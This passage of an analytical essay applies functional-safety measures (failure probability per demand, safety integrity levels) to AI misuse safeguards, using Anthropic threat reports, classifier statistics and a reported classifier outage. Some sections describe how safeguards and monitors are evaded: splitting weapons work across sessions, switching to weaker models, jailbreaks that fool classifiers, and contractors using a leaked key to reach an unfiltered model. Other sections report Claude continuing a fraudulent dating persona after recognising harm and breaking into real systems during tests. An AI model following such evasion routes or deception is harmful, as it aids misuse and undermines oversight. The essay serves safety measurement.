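If the whole campaign counts as one demand, an account ban lowers the PFD when it comes before the actor has enough help. The ban still comes too late to lower the PFD for the prompt that provoked it.

Safeguards can also change during a campaign. The developer may fix a jailbreak halfway through, or a classifier may stop working. In the earlier example, a classifier stops silently once every two years on average and is checked monthly. A single prompt has about a 2% chance of arriving during an outage, but a six-week campaign has about an 8% chance of overlapping with one.

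A developer sees accounts, which do not correspond one-to-one to people or projects. In the September report, Anthropic links nine accounts to one Russia-based group that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine did only ordinary freelance work. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application, by contrast, belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Bans also do not reliably end a campaign. In another biology case, the operator of a platform for researchers regained access within days of Anthropic's bans.

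The account is still often the best unit available. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, and matched each to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Counting actions instead of accounts would not have given them a better measure of harm. The most dangerous actor, which ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts they rated as low-risk. The campaign stood out because its operators had an AI agent link the techniques together and carry out much of the attack on its own.

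### Harm spread over harmless requests

So far, every prompt in the example has been openly harmful. Now suppose a second actor pursues the same goal through 60 questions that each look innocent, and the chatbot answers them all. The safeguards failed one demand if we count campaigns, but if we count prompts there were no demands, so the PFD is undefined.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same distinction between harm in a single message and harm that emerges only from several together. The September cases include weapons and fraud examples of the second kind. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets divided its work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group went on to test-fire a rocket, apparently without success. Separately, a buyer seeking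 goods for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane" and says this makes such activity particularly hard to identify.

The largest example is a network of dating apps that advertised its service as fully human while Claude played most of the people on it. In two weeks it produced about 2.36 million messages and reached at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the scheme for making money from it. In a few of the conversations it sampled, the model's reasoning identified harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but the model continued in character. A reviewer reading messages one at a time might have counted almost no demands, even though the whole operation was a fraud.

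Anthropic considers this route unlikely to give an actor much help with biological weapons, because it designs its classifiers to limit how useful questions on seemingly harmless topics can be. The classifiers therefore block some questions that are harmless in themselves, which makes it harder to decide who is making a demand.

### The same question from different people

A weapon-maker and a doctor might ask many of the same questions about biology. Anthropic points out that developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

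The September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that it was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

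In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The text alone could have described vaccine research, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, which added to Anthropic's concern. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. That work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. The classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave limited help.

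The third case was the orthopoxvirus application, a proposal to weaken the virus by deleting a gene. The classifiers let it through, although knowing which gene disables an immune defence is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve that effect. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. The classifiers also let most of that work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

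Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. It could enforce this clear rule without deciding what the scientists meant to do. Because the bans were based on location, they are not evidence of harmful requests, and an analyst who counted each one as a demand would be counting violations of the location rule instead.

The classifier's difficulty with such questions follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people send exactly the same question, and that for one of them it is a demand. A safeguard that sees only the text must treat them all alike. If it blocks the question with probability b, then for that question

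PFD = 1 − b, and spurious trip rate = b

so the two always add up to 1. Blocking the question 90% of the time leaves a PFD of 10% and refuses about 899 of the 999 harmless users. A better classifier of text cannot improve on this, because the texts are identical. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion from its cases: in highly technical dual-use areas, a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

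The solution is to use information about the sender. Anthropic now argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. It already exempts some vetted users from its classifiers, and in February one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. Vetting replaces a judgement about each question with one about a person or employer. It can still go wrong, for example if someone steals an exempt user's credentials.

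### Content, intent or consequence?

One can define a harmful request by its content, by the sender's intent or by its consequences, and these definitions can classify the same request differently. Suppose three people ask the same question about how a virus evades the immune system. The first is a vaccine researcher. The second works in a laboratory whose managers will secretly use the answer in a weapon. The third hopes to start an epidemic but will never get hold of a virus. All three requests have the same content, but only the third is harmful by intent and only the second by consequences.

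| Definition | Harmful requests among the three | What it makes countable | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By content: the text asks for something on a prohibited list | All three, or none if the topic is not on the list | Prompts in a log | Harmless-looking parts of a harmful project |
| By intent: the sender means to cause harm | The third person's | Actors who reveal their purpose | Actors who hide it, and people who do not know what their work is for |
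| By consequence: an answer would contribute to harm | The second person's | Harm that someone can trace to an answer | Requests that the safeguard blocked, and harm that nobody traces |

Defining a demand by its content is the most practical option. Two reviewers can apply the same list to the same prompts and check how often they agree, without knowing anything about the sender. But the vaccine researcher's prompt then counts as a demand whenever its topic is on the list, so blocking it is counted as a success for the safeguard instead of a spurious trip. The list will also be incomplete, since nobody can write down every harmful goal in advance.

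Defining demands by intent comes closest to what people usually mean by misuse, but evidence of intent is poor for the actors who matter most. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, so a count based on visible intent would mostly include careless actors. The person typing the request may also have no harmful intent. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked on biological weapons in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

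Defining a demand by its consequences fits functional safety best, since a pressure rise counts as a demand because of what would happen if the outlet stayed shut. In a plant, engineers can use physics to work that out even when the outlet opens. With a chatbot, nobody can observe what a refused user would have done with the help. Consequences can therefore reveal some of the failures, long after the event, but not the number of demands, which is needed to calculate a PFD.

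Guru and colleagues combine all these kinds of evidence in a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the actor, including how clear the intent is and how skilled the actor seems. Up to 35 more reflect the model's capacity to enable the requested harm and the interface used, and up to 30 reflect actual or potential effects. The score helps investigators decide which accounts to examine first. To count demands with it, someone would have to use judgement to set a trip point, the score at which a demand begins.

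Jailbreak tests avoid most of these problems because the testers choose the questions. In the programme that pays outside hackers to find jailbreaks, for example, Anthropic supplies eight harmful biology questions, so everyone knows in advance which requests the safeguard should block. The resulting success rate is based on demands defined by content, while an estimate of how many people will try to build a weapon is based on intent and usually counts campaigns. Before multiplying the two, an analyst has to estimate how many prompts of the tested kind each campaign would involve and how many answers it would need.

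## Can harmful requests be counted when they are mixed with ordinary traffic?

Suppose a developer counts demands by content, so that a request is a demand if it asks for any kind of help on a fixed list related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To get a demand rate, the developer needs the prevalence of these requests, meaning their true share of all exchanges.

Nobody can read every exchange on a popular chatbot, so the developer has to use a classifier to count harmful requests. The classifier will miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. Because harmless requests are far more common, even a tiny error rate on them can produce more false flags than there are harmful requests. Doctors have the same difficulty when they screen a whole population for a rare disease.

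### From flags to prevalence

Two error measures link the flags to the prevalence. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Adding the two sources of flags gives

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

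Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. The numerator removes the false flags, and the denominator scales up the result to account for harmful requests the classifier missed.

A flag rate from real traffic is available. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried out a new set of Anthropic's weapons classifiers on traffic to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model during December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If its sensitivity is 90%, which is an assumption, the prevalence depends on the false-positive rate as follows:

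| False-positive rate | Harmful requests per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 556 |
| 0.02% | 333 |
| 0.04% | 111 |
| 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.06% | −111 |

If the false-positive rate is 0.04%, a million exchanges contain 111 harmful requests, and the classifier flags 100 of them along with 400 harmless exchanges. If the rate is 0.05%, all 500 flagged exchanges are harmless. The classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges in both cases, although the false-positive rates differ by one harmless exchange in 10,000. The last row gives a negative number of harmful requests, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

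Testing the classifier on examples known to be harmless would not easily settle the matter. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless examples without a single false flag, and the examples would have to resemble real traffic. Anthropic reports that, in a preliminary test on synthetic data, a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them with no false positives. That result makes 90% a reasonable guess for sensitivity to plainly worded requests, but it is weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag the homework and news questions that real users send.

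The flag rate also changes with the blocking threshold, as it did when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic had deliberately blocked a wider "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests on Fable 5 than on earlier models.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, while an earlier Anthropic system had flagged 0.38%. They present the drop from 0.38% to the new system's 0.05% as a reduction in false positives, which makes sense if nearly all the earlier flags were false. The new system has two stages, and the first passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second for a closer look. The flag rate for the same month of traffic is therefore 5.5% or 0.05%, depending on the stage.

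A better method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged exchanges. If they judge one in five to be harmful, the developer can drop the false-positive rate from the calculation:

prevalence = flag rate × share of flags that are harmful ÷ sensitivity

With a flag rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90%, this again gives 111 per million. A sample of 500 flagged exchanges would put the estimate between about 90 and 130, as long as the readers agree on what is harmful and the sensitivity is 90%. So a few days of reading can correct for false positives. Sensitivity is much harder to establish, because the harmful requests the classifier missed are scattered among the 99.95% of exchanges it did not flag. In this example it would miss 11 per million, and a reader would have to go through about 90,000 unflagged exchanges to find one.

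### Successful jailbreaks are missing from the count

A developer who counts demands with the same classifier that blocks them has a more basic problem. The classifier stops every exchange it flags, so any harmful request that succeeds was not flagged, and the count of flags includes none of the safeguard's failures. Counting pressure rises in the flare system by how often the valve opened would likewise miss every rise in which the valve failed to open.

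For the classifier alone, sensitivity is 1 − q, where q is the chance that a demand gets past the safeguard while it is running. The developer therefore has to know q before it can work out the demand rate, although the plan was to measure the two separately and then multiply them. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 100 harmful requests among the flags from a million exchanges. The same flags are consistent with about 11 missed requests if sensitivity is 90%, 100 if it is 50%, and 900 if it is 10%.

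A sensitivity measured on ordinary harmful requests also won't apply to people who have found a jailbreak. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and none of another 100 from someone whose jailbreak always works. Dividing the 90 caught requests by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 100 harmful requests, but there were 200. The estimate leaves out the 100 jailbreak requests, which make up most of the 110 that got through.

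A second detector can help estimate the total number of harmful requests. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Similarly, if one detector finds 90 harmful requests, another finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72, or 100. The method requires the detectors' errors to be independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, were more independent than those of a second classifier of the usual kind. But a jailbreak that fools both detectors appears on neither list, so in the example with 200 requests, the estimate would still be 100.

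Anthropic now runs a different kind of detector, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far, including whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was and whether Claude refused. A record of both requests and refusals is the right kind of data for estimating a failure probability from real use. Since June 2026 the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so earlier counts were too low by an unknown amount.

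Self-assessment is better at finding harmful conversations than at measuring how common they are. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a detector with these error rates will flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. The 78% also measures agreement with the stronger classifier rather than accuracy, so harmful conversations that both missed do not lower it. The model that writes the assessment is also the one the user may just have talked into helping.

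### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

The best evidence on how many people ask for help with biological weapons comes from an accident that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* of August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to chat with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. The same setting had switched off the logging of flagged exchanges, so nobody reviewed them.

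Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Many vendors had no screening that would have kept out someone who wanted to make a weapon, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message that people had sent in the period and flag harmful biological content. The results were as follows:

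| Source of the transcripts flagged as high-risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming (paid attempts to make the model misbehave) | 378 |
| Neither of these | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

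False positives need not prevent harmful requests from being counted. The scan produced 9 flags per million exchanges, compared with 500 queries per million for the live classifiers, and only about one flag per two million exchanges remained after Anthropic excluded its own staff and the red-teamers. The comparison is loose, because the scan covered only biology, reported only high-risk cases and involved a different group of people. Still, 62 transcripts are few enough for people to read in full. A scan after the event can also use a large, slow model, because it doesn't have to keep up with the conversation as a live classifier does.

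It is less clear how many harmful requests the scan missed. The scan covered only what people wrote, not the models' answers, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that led to a dangerous reply. The red-teamers were paid to send harmful requests, so the share of their biology transcripts that the scan flagged would give an estimate of its sensitivity, at least for the tricks that red-teamers use.

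Even a perfect scan could not rule out substantial misuse among the public. If none of 50,000 people tried to get help with a weapon, the true rate in the population they came from could still be as high as 1 in 17,000, at 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, that would be about 6,000 people. The 133 million exchanges add little to this evidence because they came from only 50,000 people, and someone who has no interest in weapons one day will probably have none the next.

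Contractors also differ from the public in ways that suggest a lower rate of misuse. They were doing assigned work for pay, through accounts that a vendor could trace to them, while a member of the public can choose a chatbot specifically to get help with a weapon. There is no sign that people who wanted such help knew the filters were off, so the gap probably didn't attract them.

However, according to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used its models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers that could block anything. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring.

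The gap also reveals a source of error that the screening formula leaves out. The formula assumes that the classifier screened all the traffic, but for eleven months it screened none of this part. Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, in February 2026, did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low, and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right lesson, and writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would suspect that the person had used a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a jailbreak.

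A similar omission affected a search for misbehaviour by the models themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The scan found three cases but missed a fourth because the company had wrongly left out the set of transcripts containing it. Staff discovered that case while gathering material for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar severity. Searching this many transcripts by machine is evidently practical.

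### Bans, reports and public conversations

Developers publish few figures on harmful requests, so outsiders often use counts of banned accounts instead. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The July edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many.

The eightfold rise in banned accounts does not show that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which countries it serves, and it does not publish a breakdown or explain the increase. More users, stricter location checks and sweeps of fake accounts could each have contributed, and banning one operator's thousand accounts adds a thousand to the total.

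Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. This is consistent with broader and less precise banning, though it may also mean that people with better cases appealed. Only a tiny share of bans appears to concern the most serious misuse. The study by Guru, Moix and Klein covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

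Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material are more useful, because part of this category has something close to a trip point. The company compares the digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file with the hashes of known illegal images. Two analysts with the same list of hashes will get the same count without having to judge anyone's intent. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material, and 12,614 of them came from hash matches. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list, and that count is again uncertain because the classifier can make errors. Hash matching detects only uploads of known files, however, and a user can ask for harmful content without uploading anything.

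Anthropic's threat reports describe individual cases in depth, but the cases are not a representative sample of misuse. The company says the cases in the September edition "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The five biology cases reported in about eight months are therefore those that investigators found and chose to publish, and they could be most of what happened or a small part of it.

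OpenAI publishes even less that would help. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag possible threats of violence in ChatGPT and trained staff then review them in context, but it gives no numbers. For fraud, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and that identifying scams accounts for millions of interactions a month. If both statements count the same kind of interaction, people use ChatGPT to run scams at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI presented the ratio as good news, and it does not explain how it recognises a scammer who asks for help with an ordinary-looking email.

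Anyone can check public collections of conversations. WildChat, from which Yu and colleagues took their prevalence figures, contains about a million conversations whose users agreed to their publication. People planning a serious crime are unlikely to agree to that, and a request that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about once. The mix of harmless topics also differs from that of a commercial service. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. If both systems processed the same traffic and were about equally sensitive, their false-positive rates differed by about 350 per million, more than three times the 111 harmful requests per million in the earlier example.

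### Counting attackers instead of prompts

For rare and catastrophic harms, the alternative is to estimate how many people or groups would attempt them, without using the traffic. A rough calculation shows why the traffic helps so little. Suppose that 50 people a year try to make a biological weapon with one chatbot, that each sends 60 prompts, and that the chatbot handles ten billion exchanges a year. Their 3,000 prompts would be 0.3 per million exchanges. With a false-positive rate of 0.04%, the classifier would produce more than a thousand false flags for each of these prompts. If the number of attackers doubled, the flag rate would rise from 0.05% to about 0.05003%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

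Anthropic's August report includes an estimate of this top-down kind for novel biological weapons, which Mowshowitz summarises. It concerns well-resourced groups, such as states, and multiplies the probabilities of three steps:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A given group attempts to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 | 1% | 10% |
| Someone releases it within a decade, deliberately or by accident | 5% | 20% |
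| All three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Mowshowitz reports overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both figures are ten times the product of the three steps for one group, which suggests that Anthropic had about ten such groups in mind. With ten groups, the first step implies between 0.1 and 1 attempt, presumably also per decade. This is the closest the calculation comes to a demand rate, because the other two steps concern what happens after an attempt begins. But it covers the whole world, so to get the demand rate for one chatbot, an analyst would have to multiply it by the chance that a group with its own scientists would use that chatbot.

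Mowshowitz objects to several of the inputs. Given the historical record, he thinks 1% to 10% is too low for the chance that a large state attempts such a weapon if it believes it could succeed. He also thinks the estimated chance of release is far too low, especially for accidental release. He points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps, so it cannot stay fixed while the models improve.

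The first objection has some official support. In its post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several state actors probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If several of ten groups already have programmes, a 10% chance of an attempt looks low. But a weapons programme is not necessarily an attempt to make something worse than Covid-19, so the 10% estimate may be consistent with the assessment.

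Unlike states, individuals and small groups are too numerous to list. Their past attacks may also be a poor guide, because they date from a time when an attack required more expertise. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, reports Anthropic's view that even lone individuals can now create threats that were not possible a year ago. If so, more people have to be counted as models become more capable, and a top-down estimate has to be redone for each generation of models.

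One clear advantage of the top-down method over counting flags is that it includes attackers whose jailbreaks work, because it does not depend on detecting them.

### Which harms have a usable rate?

A demand rate used to set a safety integrity level can be approximate, because each level covers a tenfold range. An error of a factor of two or three will often leave the required level unchanged, while an error of a factor of ten always moves it by one level. Even a mediocre detector can measure common harms accurately enough for this purpose. The table below uses the prevalence of two categories in WildChat. It assumes a detector like self-assessment, with a sensitivity of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and an analyst whose estimate of the false-positive rate is slightly wrong.

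| Category | True prevalence | Estimate if the analyst assumes 0.8% | Estimate if the analyst assumes 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 6.17% | 5.69% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.31% | −0.21% |

The mistake changes the estimate for sexual content by about 4% in either direction, but it makes the estimate for self-harm either six times too high or negative. A developer could still measure self-harm requests by reading a random sample of exchanges, since 100,000 exchanges would contain about 50 of them. Readers would have a fair chance of recognising these requests because many people in distress write openly. Both categories therefore have a usable rate, or could have one if developers read the samples and published the results.

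Uploads of known abuse images also have a usable count, because they can be matched against the hash lists. The number of fraudulent requests can be estimated only to an order of magnitude at best, because a competent scammer's requests look like office work and, as the dating-app network shows, counting message by message can miss a lot.

The flag rate gives only an upper limit on the prevalence of requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since the false-positive rate cannot be below zero, prevalence cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. For the December 2025 traffic, that limit is 556 per million if sensitivity is 90%. A developer that treated the limit as the true rate would be cautious, but it might set a requirement hundreds of times stricter than necessary. The limit could also be too low if a jailbreak were widely shared, because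 the jailbreak would lower the sensitivity without anyone knowing. At a sensitivity of 10%, the same flag rate would give a limit of 5,000 harmful requests per million.

The only figures for whole campaigns to build a biological weapon are top-down estimates, and Anthropic's range for the number of attempts spans a factor of ten even if its inputs are accepted. An analyst can use such a range to test whether a safeguard would be good enough if attempts were at the upper end, but treating the midpoint as a measured demand rate would make the result look more precise than it is.

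## Would a chatbot's safeguards be in low-demand, high-demand or continuous mode?

The choice between low-demand and high-demand mode depends only on whether demands come more than once a year. OpenAI's statements suggest that people ask ChatGPT for help with scams several hundred thousand times a month, which would be hundreds of demands an hour. Even if that count were 100,000 times too high, the safeguards would still be in high-demand mode.

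Weapons campaigns could put the safeguards in either low-demand or high-demand mode. Anthropic's estimate for states and similar groups implies at most about one attempt per decade worldwide, which is low demand for any single chatbot. If 50 individuals a year also try, the mode is high-demand. The mode also depends on what counts as a demand. One campaign a year of 60 prompts is low demand if the whole campaign counts as one demand, but high demand if each prompt counts separately.

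Campaigns also last for weeks, and Lundteigen and Rausand's hazard-rate formulas leave out the duration of a demand. If 50 campaigns a year last six weeks each, about six are under way at any moment, so almost any outage of a classifier will overlap with one. Daily checks would rarely find an outage before a campaign could benefit from it, but they would outnumber the campaigns seven to one. That ratio suggests low demand under the method of Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who would classify functions by comparing how often demands and tests occur.

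### A classifier that screens every exchange

An output classifier reads every response, whether or not anyone has asked for something harmful, so it is arguably a continuous function. If the service holds each response until the classifier passes it, the classifier releases responses much as a railway signal releases trains, and Lundteigen and Rausand class railway signalling as continuous. Timing also supports this view, since exida's *Mode (Continuous)*, a glossary entry from a functional safety consultancy, applies the term when demands are frequent compared with tests. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, a stopped classifier would miss one within about a minute and a half, long before a daily check.

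The argument for demand mode is that a safeguard can monitor continuously but act only when needed. According to the IEC text that Omron reproduces, a demand-mode function has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs. One of its examples is a car's anti-lock brakes, which monitor the wheels throughout a journey but intervene only when a wheel is about to lock. The flare system's pressure transmitter also takes readings continuously. A classifier likewise leaves harmless responses unchanged, and if it stops working, nothing hazardous happens until someone sends a harmful request. By contrast, an aircraft whose rudder control fails is in danger even if nothing else happens.

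Demand mode describes the classifier better, and for common harms that means high-demand mode. Refusal training is closer to continuous mode, because it shapes every answer the model writes, including the harmless ones.

The choice between high-demand and continuous mode has few practical consequences. Marszal calls it "a distinction without a difference" in the Kenexis podcast, since engineers use failure frequencies for both. As Lundteigen and colleagues point out, IEC 61511 also requires SIL 2 functions in both modes to survive at least one hardware fault, a requirement that doesn't apply to low-demand SIL 2 functions. A chatbot developer could meet this requirement by running a second copy of the classifier on another server. This would protect against a server failure but not against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that gets past one copy will also get past the other.

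Classifying the failures is more useful than classifying the function. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) recommends choosing case by case between a failure rate over time and a failure probability per demand. In its account, a rate often suits sensors that are always active, and a probability per demand often suits devices that something has to activate. By that rule, a rate suits a classifier's outages, and a probability per demand suits jailbreaks.

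### A billion exchanges a day

The following calculation is only an illustration, but its scale is realistic. TechRound reports that ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed. Suppose that a chatbot handles a billion exchanges a day, that one in a million is a harmful request, and that the safeguards have a PFD of 0.001. Then

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 demands a day, or about 42 an hour

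42 × 0.001 = 0.042 failures an hour, or one a day

In the PFD column of the SIL table, these safeguards fall at the best end of SIL 2. In the PFH column, a SIL 1 function must have fewer than 0.00001 failures an hour, and the chatbot's failure rate is about 4,000 times that limit. To meet it, the safeguards would need a PFD of about 0.00000024, or one failure in roughly four million harmful requests. That is about 40 times stricter than the lowest PFD target that IEC 61508 allows for a single protective system.

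A developer who described these safeguards as "SIL 2" based on their PFD would therefore mislead most readers. Even a PFD in the SIL 4 band would let through one harmful response every 10 to 100 days. *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, similarly warns that a machinery safety function rated SIL 1 by its PFD could allow about one hazardous event per shift at one demand an hour.

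The PFD band also doesn't account for growth in traffic. If traffic rises tenfold and the mix of requests stays the same, the PFD needed to meet the SIL 1 ceiling falls to 0.000000024. The required PFH stays at 0.00001 per hour, just as the flare function's PFH target was the same at any demand rate.

### Per user or for the whole service?

Dividing by the number of users gives a very different result. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The table below divides the example's failures in three ways. The middle row is for 10,000 hypothetical small companies that share the traffic equally and use identical safeguards.

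| What the rate covers | Failures per hour | Position in the PFH column |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service | 0.042 | About 4,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling |
| One of 10,000 small companies | 0.0000042 | SIL 1 |
| One of a billion users | 0.000000000042 | Below the SIL 4 band, so better than SIL 4 |

There are 365 harmful responses a year in every row. Whether the safeguards fail to meet the weakest level or surpass the strictest depends only on the choice of denominator.

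IEC 61508 does not resolve this because its table is based on one plant with one hazard. In the text Omron reproduces, the hazard rate covers specified hazards, and engineers compare it with the tolerable risk of a specific application. Opening a second refinery in another country doesn't change the risk to people near the first. A chatbot is a single service with users in most countries, so one could treat it as one very large plant or as a billion tiny ones.

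Car and aircraft makers also produce many copies of one design. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists targets from several industries, including no more than one failure per 100 million driving hours for road vehicles. If 100 million cars each drove for an hour a day and only just met that target, the fleet would have one failure a day, the same as the chatbot. This comparison is the best argument for a per-user rate, because a larger fleet causes more accidents but also carries more people, and few people would call a car less safe because there were more of them on the road.

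The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates both kinds of rate when it discovers a fault in an airliner. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the method. Fleet risk is the expected number of fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life, and the guideline for corrective action on passenger fleets is 0.02. Individual risk is the chance of fatal injury per flight hour, with a guideline of one in ten million. Individual risk matters most for a fleet so small that it will probably never have an accident, even though each flight is unacceptably dangerous.

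The Boeing 737 MAX shows why regulators of a large fleet also need to consider the total number of expected crashes. According to the newspaper The Columbian, the FAA's method projected in 2018 that an uncorrected flaw in the flight controls would cause 15.4 crashes over the fleet's life, 770 times the guideline. If the fleet flew 400 million hours in that time (4,000 aircraft flying about 3,000 hours a year for 33 years), that would be one crash per 26 million flight hours, which is within the individual guideline. A regulator who looked only at the hourly rate could have concluded that the flaw needed no correction.

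Dividing by users has another weakness for a chatbot, because the users are often not the people in danger. Someone in crisis who receives advice on self-harm is both user and victim, but a scammer's victim may never have used the chatbot. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, asks companies to consider both individual and societal risk, and to judge individual risk for the people at greatest risk, including those off-site. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* similarly allows analysts to calculate individual risk for a subset of more dangerous flights. If all 365 failures in the example reached the same 100,000 people in crisis, the rate per person in that group would be 10,000 times the average for all users.

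For catastrophic harm, even a correct individual risk can be falsely reassuring. Suppose that once in 10,000 years, a chatbot's help leads to an attack that kills 1% of humanity. Each person's risk is then one in a million a year, which Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives as the usual limit for a "broadly acceptable" risk. Yet Goldman and Tsotsos cite a British target that nuclear reactor failures that could kill more than 100 people should happen less than once in ten million years. The attack would be a thousand times more frequent than that limit and far deadlier.

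A rate for the whole service is therefore the right one for catastrophic harm, and a regulator can limit it by restricting how much the service is used as well as by demanding better safeguards. The United States has restricted numbers in this way for self-driving cars. RAND, a research organisation, described an exemption process that let a company sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that did not meet federal safety standards. It calculated that raising the cap to 25,000 or 100,000, as had been proposed, would increase exposure to the risk between ten and 40 times, even though each car would be no more dangerous.

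### Why the hourly measure does not rescue the chatbot

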